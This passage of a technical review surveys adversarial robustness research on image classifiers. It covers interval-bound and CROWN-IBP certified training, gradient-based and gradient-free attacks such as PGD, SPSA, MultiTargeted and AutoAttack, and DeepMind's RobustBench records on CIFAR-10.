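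The ETH lab did not run DeepMind's system for comparison, explaining that its public code had no residual networks, the type with shortcut connections that the lab was studying. It did rewrite DeepMind's schedule and loss as a single line in its own training language, and that line is identical to the scheme it calls "Baseline". On an 18-layer network, a version of this baseline stayed near chance, at 10.2% accuracy, while ETH's new schemes reached verified errors of about 79%. This suggests that DeepMind's recipe did not transfer easily to deep networks, but DeepMind had no part in tuning it for that test.

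### The correction and CROWN-IBP

To reach 67.96% verified error at 8/255, DeepMind's CIFAR-10 network needed an extra loss, missing from the formula for L above, on adversarial examples found with PGD. Zhang and colleagues report this in a note to their results, citing direct communication with the IBP team. Without the extra loss, the verified error was 72.91% with the exact solver and 73.52% with intervals alone. They add that DeepMind trained its CIFAR-10 networks at 1.1 times the test radius, which the original paper did not state explicitly.

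Gowal and Robert Stanforth, two of the IBP paper's lead authors, co-wrote the paper that made the correction, and Zhang did some of the work as an intern at DeepMind. The correction reduces IBP's lead over Wong and colleagues' published result from 10.3 points to 5.3 and leaves plain IBP almost level with DeepMind's learned verifiers, whose 73.33% was for a slightly smaller radius. It does not affect the MNIST results.

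Zhang's paper mainly presented CROWN-IBP, a method that addresses a weakness of interval training. Before the network has adapted, the intervals are so wide that the loss gives the optimiser little guidance, and training can fail. CROWN-IBP uses intervals to bound the inner layers, then makes a single backward pass with CROWN's linear bounds to bound the final scores. This avoids the most computationally intensive part of CROWN, repeating the backward pass for every inner layer. In most experiments, training relied mainly on the linear bound at first and gradually shifted to intervals. At 2/255, where linear methods had always done better, the group kept the linear bound throughout.

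The best CROWN-IBP networks had these verified errors, all from fast bounds and without an exact solver:

| Test | IBP, DeepMind's network | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.24% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 8.21% | 7.02% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 55.88% | 46.03% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 73.52% (without the PGD loss) | 66.94% |

Part of the gain at 8/255 came from better training settings. Zhang and colleagues also trained plain IBP with a revised schedule and several choices of κ, which brought its verified error down to 70.81%. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP beat Wong and colleagues' published 46.11% by less than a tenth of a point, though it also made fewer errors on clean images. Training still took a lot of computation, with each CIFAR-10 network needing 3,200 passes through the training images on 32 cores of Google's specialised chips.

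In 2020 ETH returned to tighter relaxations with COLT, in which Mislav Balunović and Vechev combined adversarial training with the DeepZ relaxation. They had noticed that training with intervals often worked better, and they suspected that tighter relaxations made the optimisation problem harder. ETH's next paper on the subject tested that suspicion.

### Why looser bounds trained better

Jovanović and colleagues trained the same convolutional MNIST network with different relaxations and measured what share of test images each could certify at ε = 0.3. Intervals certified 86.8%, DeepPoly (or CROWN) 70.2% and DeepZ 69.8%, even though intervals are the loosest of the three on an ordinary network.

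The paper proves that if one relaxation is always tighter than another, its best certifiable network is at least as good as the other's. The simplified hybrid zonotope hBox is always tighter than intervals, yet training with it certified only 83.7%. A better network must therefore exist, but gradient descent fails to find it. The group traced this failure to two properties of the training loss.

Some relaxations make the loss jump when the weights change slightly. Take an input x between −1 and 1, a weight w, and the output ReLU(x + w) + 1. If w is zero or slightly negative, DeepPoly uses the flat lower line and finds a lower bound of 1, which is exact. If w is slightly positive, it switches to the sloping line, and the bound drops to w, close to 0. The gradient on one side of the jump doesn't reflect it, so a small training step can raise the loss sharply. Interval and DeepZ bounds always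 change continuously with the weights.

DeepZ has a different problem, which the paper calls sensitivity. The slope of its lines, u/(u − ℓ), depends on the weights. Each layer therefore feeds fractions into further fractions. When the first-layer weights move along a straight line, the final bound can become a ratio of polynomials whose degree grows with depth and width. With M neurons per layer and B further ReLU blocks after the first, the degree can reach

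$$2 \cdot 3^{B} M^{B+1},$$

or 60,000 for 100 neurons per layer and one further block. This is a worst case, but it suggests a landscape with many places where gradient descent can get stuck. Interval bounds are made of straight pieces instead. DeepPoly suffers from both problems.

The explanation fits results on four datasets, although five relaxations are too few to separate the effects cleanly. Two further experiments support it. When the group widened the intervals, the share of certified images fell from about 85% to 13%, so looseness alone does not help. The group also altered the tighter relaxations to remove jumps or reduce sensitivity, but each fix tended to worsen another property, and none of the altered versions beat intervals.

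Zhang and colleagues had earlier offered a compatible explanation. The interval calculation is itself an ordinary ReLU network of the same depth, whose inputs are the darkest and brightest permitted versions of an image, and optimisers already handle such networks well. Under Wong's method, the weights stopped growing or even shrank as ε increased, which tightened the bounds but left the network less able to classify.

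### How interval training has held up

By 2025 every leading method of this kind used intervals in some form, but the best of them mixed in adversarial examples. ETH's SABR first uses PGD to find a harmful point, then propagates a small box around that point instead of the full range. MTL-IBP, from a group that included Dvijotham, Stanforth and Rudy Bunel of the original IBP paper, adds the loss from PGD to the loss from intervals:

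$$L = (1-\tau)\,L_{\mathrm{PGD}} + \tau\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}.$$

This makes explicit the kind of mixture that had helped DeepMind's CIFAR-10 network in 2018. The mixed loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound, but the final proof is no weaker because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) tested how much these refinements had improved results. The ETH group retrained the main interval-based methods with one network design, careful tuning and the same verifier, the group's own MN-BaB. It left out methods that do not use intervals, such as COLT, because interval-based ones already performed better. The table gives the share of test images that each method classified correctly (clean) and the share that the verifier proved safe (certified, or 100% minus verified error).

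| CIFAR-10 | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 48.25% | 32.59% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| PGD training | 88.67% | about 0% | 78.71% | about 0% |

At 8/255, the certified shares of IBP and MTL-IBP differ by only 0.13 points, but MTL-IBP is still the better method because it classifies almost six points more of the clean images correctly. At 2/255, it leads clearly on both measures. The IBP in this table is also stronger than DeepMind's original, because other researchers added better starting weights, an extra regularisation term and batch normalisation in 2021. Even so, progress at 8/255 has been slow. DeepMind's 67.96% verified error corresponds to a certified share of 32.04%, only about three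 points below the best result in the table.

The zeros for PGD training reflect the limits of verification. Mao and colleagues gave the verifier 1,000 seconds per image, and it proved none of the first ten safe. Under attacks at 8/255, the PGD-trained network still classified 35.93% of images correctly, almost the same as SABR's 36.11%, and a newer form of adversarial training reached 42.48%. At this radius, even the best certified method has clean accuracy about 24 points lower than PGD training.

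Researchers still disagree about how to rank the methods. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) object that CTBench tuned each method to a single compromise, which often favoured certified accuracy over clean accuracy. They search automatically for each method's Pareto front, the set of settings for which neither accuracy can rise without lowering the other. In this comparison, recent advances look smaller than their developers claimed, especially at larger radii, and no method is best throughout. SABR generally does best when clean accuracy matters most, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy does.

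Another approach tries to reduce the drop in clean accuracy by using adversarial training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) first trains a "teacher" network on adversarial examples alone. A second network of the same design then learns to imitate the teacher's internal features, while a loss that mixes PGD and interval bounds keeps it verifiable. The resulting networks combine clean and certified accuracy better than networks trained by the same methods without a teacher, and a verifier can prove far more about them than about their teachers.

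## Whose networks best withstood actual attacks?

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DeepMind's networks resisted attacks best from October 2020 until 2023. Madry's 2017 network had 45.8% accuracy under attack (100% minus attack error) against 20 steps of PGD, and DeepMind's best had 66.56% in 2021 against much stronger attacks. Much of that gain came from extra training images, which other groups have since used to reach higher accuracy. As of April 2026, the record on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, was 73.71%, set by Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024.

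### Madry's public challenges

In the summer of 2017, the MIT lab invited attacks on its MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *MNIST challenge*, released the training code but kept the network's weights secret, so attackers had to craft perturbations on other networks and hope they transferred. The best such attack left the MNIST network with 92.76% accuracy at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, no submitted attack lowered accuracy below the 63.39% left by the lab's own opening attack (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017, *CIFAR10 challenge*).

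The lab then released the weights, which let attackers compute gradients directly. Its own PGD attack, with 100 steps and 50 random restarts, cut the MNIST accuracy to 89.62%. When the lab closed the challenge in May 2022, after more than four years of attempts, the best attack had cut it to 88.00%. That is only 162 more failures among the 10,000 test images, which supports Madry's conjecture that other gradient attacks would find little that PGD misses.

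But MNIST is an unusually easy case. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), a paper from Madry's circle, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues pointed out that most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. A network can therefore erase small perturbations by rounding each pixel to black or white, which doesn't work on CIFAR-10. Adding this step alone gave nearly the best known robustness on MNIST at ε = 0.1.

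### DeepMind as a tester

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, argued that many defences only made adversarial examples harder to find. Some included steps that have no usable gradient, for example, so PGD had nothing to follow. The DeepMind team got around this with SPSA, an older optimisation method that needs no gradients. It shifts every pixel slightly up or down at random, applies the opposite shift as well, and estimates the slope of the attacker's objective f from the difference:

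$$g = \frac{f(x+\delta v) - f(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\,v.$$

Here v is a random pattern of +1s and −1s, and δ is the size of the shift. The attack averages g over many patterns before each step.

| Defence | Test | Accuracy in the original kind of evaluation | Accuracy under DeepMind's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | under 10% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
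| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | under 1% |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |
| Madry's adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | just under 47% |

The guided denoiser had won a competition for defences, but ordinary PGD defeated it once the team attacked the denoiser and the classifier together. Only Madry's method held up. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on just 0.2% of images, though Uesato and colleagues called this evidence "far from conclusive". Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner reached similar conclusions about hidden gradients at about the same time. Athalye and Carlini then joined Madry and others to write guidelines for testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which observes that other researchers quickly refute most papers that propose a defence.

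DeepMind's next attack, MultiTargeted, changed what PGD tries to maximise. A common version of PGD raises the score of whichever wrong class is currently closest to the true class, y:

$$\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y.$$

PGD can miss an adversarial example by moving in the wrong direction. Suppose an image can change only in one direction or its opposite, and an adversarial example exists only at one end of the permitted range. Towards the other end, a different wrong class gains on the true class but never overtakes it. PGD starts at a random point and goes the wrong way half the time, so two attempts succeed with a probability of 75%. MultiTargeted makes a separate attempt for each wrong class t, maximising z_t − z_y, the logit of t minus that of the true class y, and always succeeds here. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019)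 proved that MultiTargeted finds the best perturbation whenever the network behaves linearly within ε.

In August 2019 DeepMind took first place on both of Madry's leaderboards with a version that alternated between MultiTargeted and ordinary PGD. It cut accuracy to 88.36% on MNIST and 44.03% on CIFAR-10. The MNIST entry finished seventh by the time the challenge closed. (The leaderboard dates one of the stronger entries to 29 February 2019, a day that did not exist; 2020 is more likely.)

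MultiTargeted had an advantage only on CIFAR-10. With the same amount of computation, MultiTargeted alone cut the network's accuracy to 44.05% and well-tuned PGD cut it to 44.51%. On MNIST, tuned PGD did better, cutting accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues found that robust CIFAR-10 networks are close to linear around each image while Madry's MNIST network is not, which fits their theorem.

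### A common test

Until 2020, each group chose its own attack, and the choice could change the ranking. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen then combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. Two are forms of PGD that set their own step size, and one of these targets wrong classes one at a time, as MultiTargeted does. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction, and the fourth uses no gradients. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

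RobustBench, which Croce, Hein and colleagues launched in October 2020, tests every network with AutoAttack. The benchmark excludes some kinds of defence that block standard attacks, such as those with zero gradients, and replaces AutoAttack's figure if someone finds a stronger attack. One 2021 defence, built on a DeepMind network, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% when testers added adversarial examples made on that network.

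AutoAttack seems reliable for networks trained with ordinary adversarial training. It leaves Madry's CIFAR-10 network with 44.04% accuracy, almost exactly the same as MultiTargeted does. Adding MultiTargeted lowers AutoAttack's figures for DeepMind's 2020 and 2021 entries by at most 0.13 percentage points.

### More data, with or without labels

Schmidt's paper also gave a reason why CIFAR-10 accuracy was so low. A network trained with Madry's method classified almost all its training images correctly under attack but only 47% of test images. Schmidt and colleagues studied this gap in a simple model, two overlapping Gaussian clouds of points in d dimensions, one for each class. A single training example is enough to classify 99% of clean points correctly. To do the same under attack, for ε in a certain range, the number of examples n must satisfy

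$$\frac{c}{\log d} \le \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \le c',$$

where c and c′ are constants. The requirement grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions, and no training algorithm can avoid it. Real photographs are not Gaussian clouds, so this made a shortage of data a plausible explanation for CIFAR-10 without proving it.

DeepMind answered that the extra examples need no labels. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, split the error under attack into two parts:

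$$\text{error under attack} \;\le\; \text{clean error} + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{x'} \ell\big(f(x'), f(x)\big)\Big].$$

The second part measures how often a perturbation changes the network's answer, whether or not that answer was correct, so training on unlabelled images can reduce it. It is the larger part for Madry's network. The team penalised such changes directly, and also had an ordinary classifier predict labels for adversarial training. With 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, accuracy under a 20-step attack was 54.1%, compared with 55.5% when the team supplied all the labels and 32.5% with the 4,000 labelled images alone. In Schmidt's Gaussian model, the team proved that about the same number of unlabelled examples can replace all but one of the labelled examples that the original result required.

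The team then added images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered by web search, and measured accuracy against MultiTargeted. It compared its method with TRADES, a 2019 method from another group that also penalises changes in the network's answer. On the same 34-layer network, TRADES scored 52.58% and DeepMind's method, with 200,000 extra images, scored 53.35%. A 106-layer network raised this to 56.30%. Most of the gain therefore came with depth, although the deeper network might not have done as well without the extra images. With 500,000 images, the 34-layer network's accuracy fell to 48.99%, which Uesato and colleagues attributed to more pictures from outside the ten classes.

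Carmon and colleagues, including Ludwig Schmidt, independently developed almost the same method and got better results. RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 59.53% for their 28-layer network and 56.03% for DeepMind's. It also lists DeepMind's network as having 28 layers, but the clean accuracy of 86.46% matches that of DeepMind's 106-layer network.

### Cheaper training and early stopping

DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon both tried to reduce the computation that adversarial training requires. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, noticed that training against only one or two PGD steps made the loss very uneven around each image. Short attacks then failed although adversarial examples still existed. The DeepMind team measured this unevenness as the largest error of a straight-line prediction within ε:

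$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^{\top}\nabla_x \ell(x)\big|.$$

The team penalised both γ and the predicted change in loss, because keeping both small limits how far any perturbation can raise the loss. Finding the point of largest error took far fewer steps than a full attack, and training on ImageNet was five times faster.

On CIFAR-10, the network trained with the new penalty scored 52.81% under a multi-targeted attack, while the team's own version of Madry's method scored 49.79% with the same design. Under a weaker 20-step attack, Madry's method was ahead, 57.94% to 56.44%. Part of the improvement over earlier results came from replacing ReLUs with a smooth activation function, which raised Madry's method from 46.89% to 49.79% without the penalty. The published TRADES network scored 52.5% under the multi-targeted attack.

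Carnegie Mellon found an even simpler way to cut training time. In *Fast Is Better than Free* (2020), Wong, Leslie Rice and Kolter returned to the one-step attack that had failed for Madry's lab and started it from a random point within ε. This trained a usable CIFAR-10 network in six minutes. Their 18-layer network scores 43.21% on RobustBench, less than a percentage point below Madry's much larger one. Training could still collapse suddenly and leave the network with no resistance to PGD, so they had to watch for this and stop in time. DeepMind continued to train its later record networks against multi-step attacks instead.

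The second Carnegie Mellon result, *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020), showed that accuracy under attack on test images peaks partway through training and then falls, while accuracy on training images continues to rise. Stopping at the peak let plain PGD training match nearly all the improvements that researchers had claimed since Madry. Their network scores 53.42% on RobustBench, compared with 53.08% for TRADES, though the comparison is imperfect because their network is twice as wide and TRADES was tested at a slightly smaller radius, 0.031. Still, some of the gap that Schmidt's group had attributed to too little data came from training for too long. The result led DeepMind to adopt early stopping in its next papers.

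### DeepMind's records

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) evaluated these methods in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They varied the loss, network size, activation function and unlabelled data separately, then combined what worked. The best recipe used large networks, a smooth activation function and weight averaging, in which the final network uses a running average of the weights from many training steps. It reached 65.88% with unlabelled images and 57.20% without, 6.35 and 3.46 points above earlier work. The same recipe also worked without modification on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where it raised the best result by 8.46 points to 36.88%.

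Rice, Wong and Kolter at Carnegie Mellon had found that data augmentation, which alters training images to create more variety, did no better than early stopping. In March 2021 Rebuffi and colleagues at DeepMind found that augmentation did help when they combined it with weight averaging. One effective method was CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another. With CutMix, their network reached 60.07% without extra images. Adding a million images from a generator trained only on CIFAR-10's own training set raised the figure to 64.20%. Later that year Gowal and colleagues used 100 million generated images and reached 66.10%, almost as much as DeepMind's best network with real extra photographs.

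The table shows RobustBench's figures, in per cent. WRN stands for wide residual network, and the numbers in a name such as WRN-70-16 are the network's depth and width. All the results come from AutoAttack, and those for DeepMind's 2020 and 2021 networks also include MultiTargeted.

| Result | Network | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | WRN-34-10 | none | 87.14 | 44.04 |
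| Qin and colleagues, 2019 | WRN-40-8 | none | 86.28 | 52.84 |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | WRN-28-10 | unlabelled | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020 | WRN-34-20 | none | 85.34 | 53.42 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WRN-34-20 | none | 85.64 | 56.82 |
| Same | WRN-70-16 | none | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| Same | WRN-28-10 | unlabelled | 89.48 | 62.76 |
| Same | WRN-70-16 | unlabelled | 91.10 | 65.87 |
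| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | WRN-70-16 | 1 million generated | 88.54 | 64.20 |
| Same | WRN-70-16 | unlabelled | 92.23 | 66.56 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | WRN-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68 | 73.71 |

Judging by the entries' dates, DeepMind led RobustBench both with and without extra data in October 2020. At the end of 2022 it still had the three best results, at 66.56%, 66.10% and 65.87%. They ranked 11th to 13th in April 2026, behind only networks from 2023 or later.

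Better training methods account for about three points of DeepMind's 2020 gains. Its recipe beat Rice, Wong and Kolter by 3.4 points on a WRN-34-20 and Carmon's group by 3.2 on a WRN-28-10, although the second comparison may not have used identical extra images. With unlabelled images, moving from the WRN-28-10 to the larger WRN-70-16 added another 3.1 points. Without them, moving to it from the WRN-34-20 added only 0.3. The unlabelled images made the biggest difference, raising the WRN-70-16's score by 8.7 points. An 18-layer DeepMind network trained with 100 million generated images scores 58.50%, over 14 points more than Madry's larger network, so size mattered less than one might infer from the large networks at the top.

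Later groups improved on DeepMind's results mainly by using more and better generated images. A 2023 entry used the same WRN-70-16 design with half as many images, from a better generator, and reached 70.69%. Bartoldson's network also classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly, only about one point below the ordinarily trained network on the leaderboard.

RobustBench labels only one of its CIFAR-10 networks as verifiably robust, a five-layer network trained with CROWN-IBP. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is just 32.64%, but its proven robust accuracy is 32.24%.
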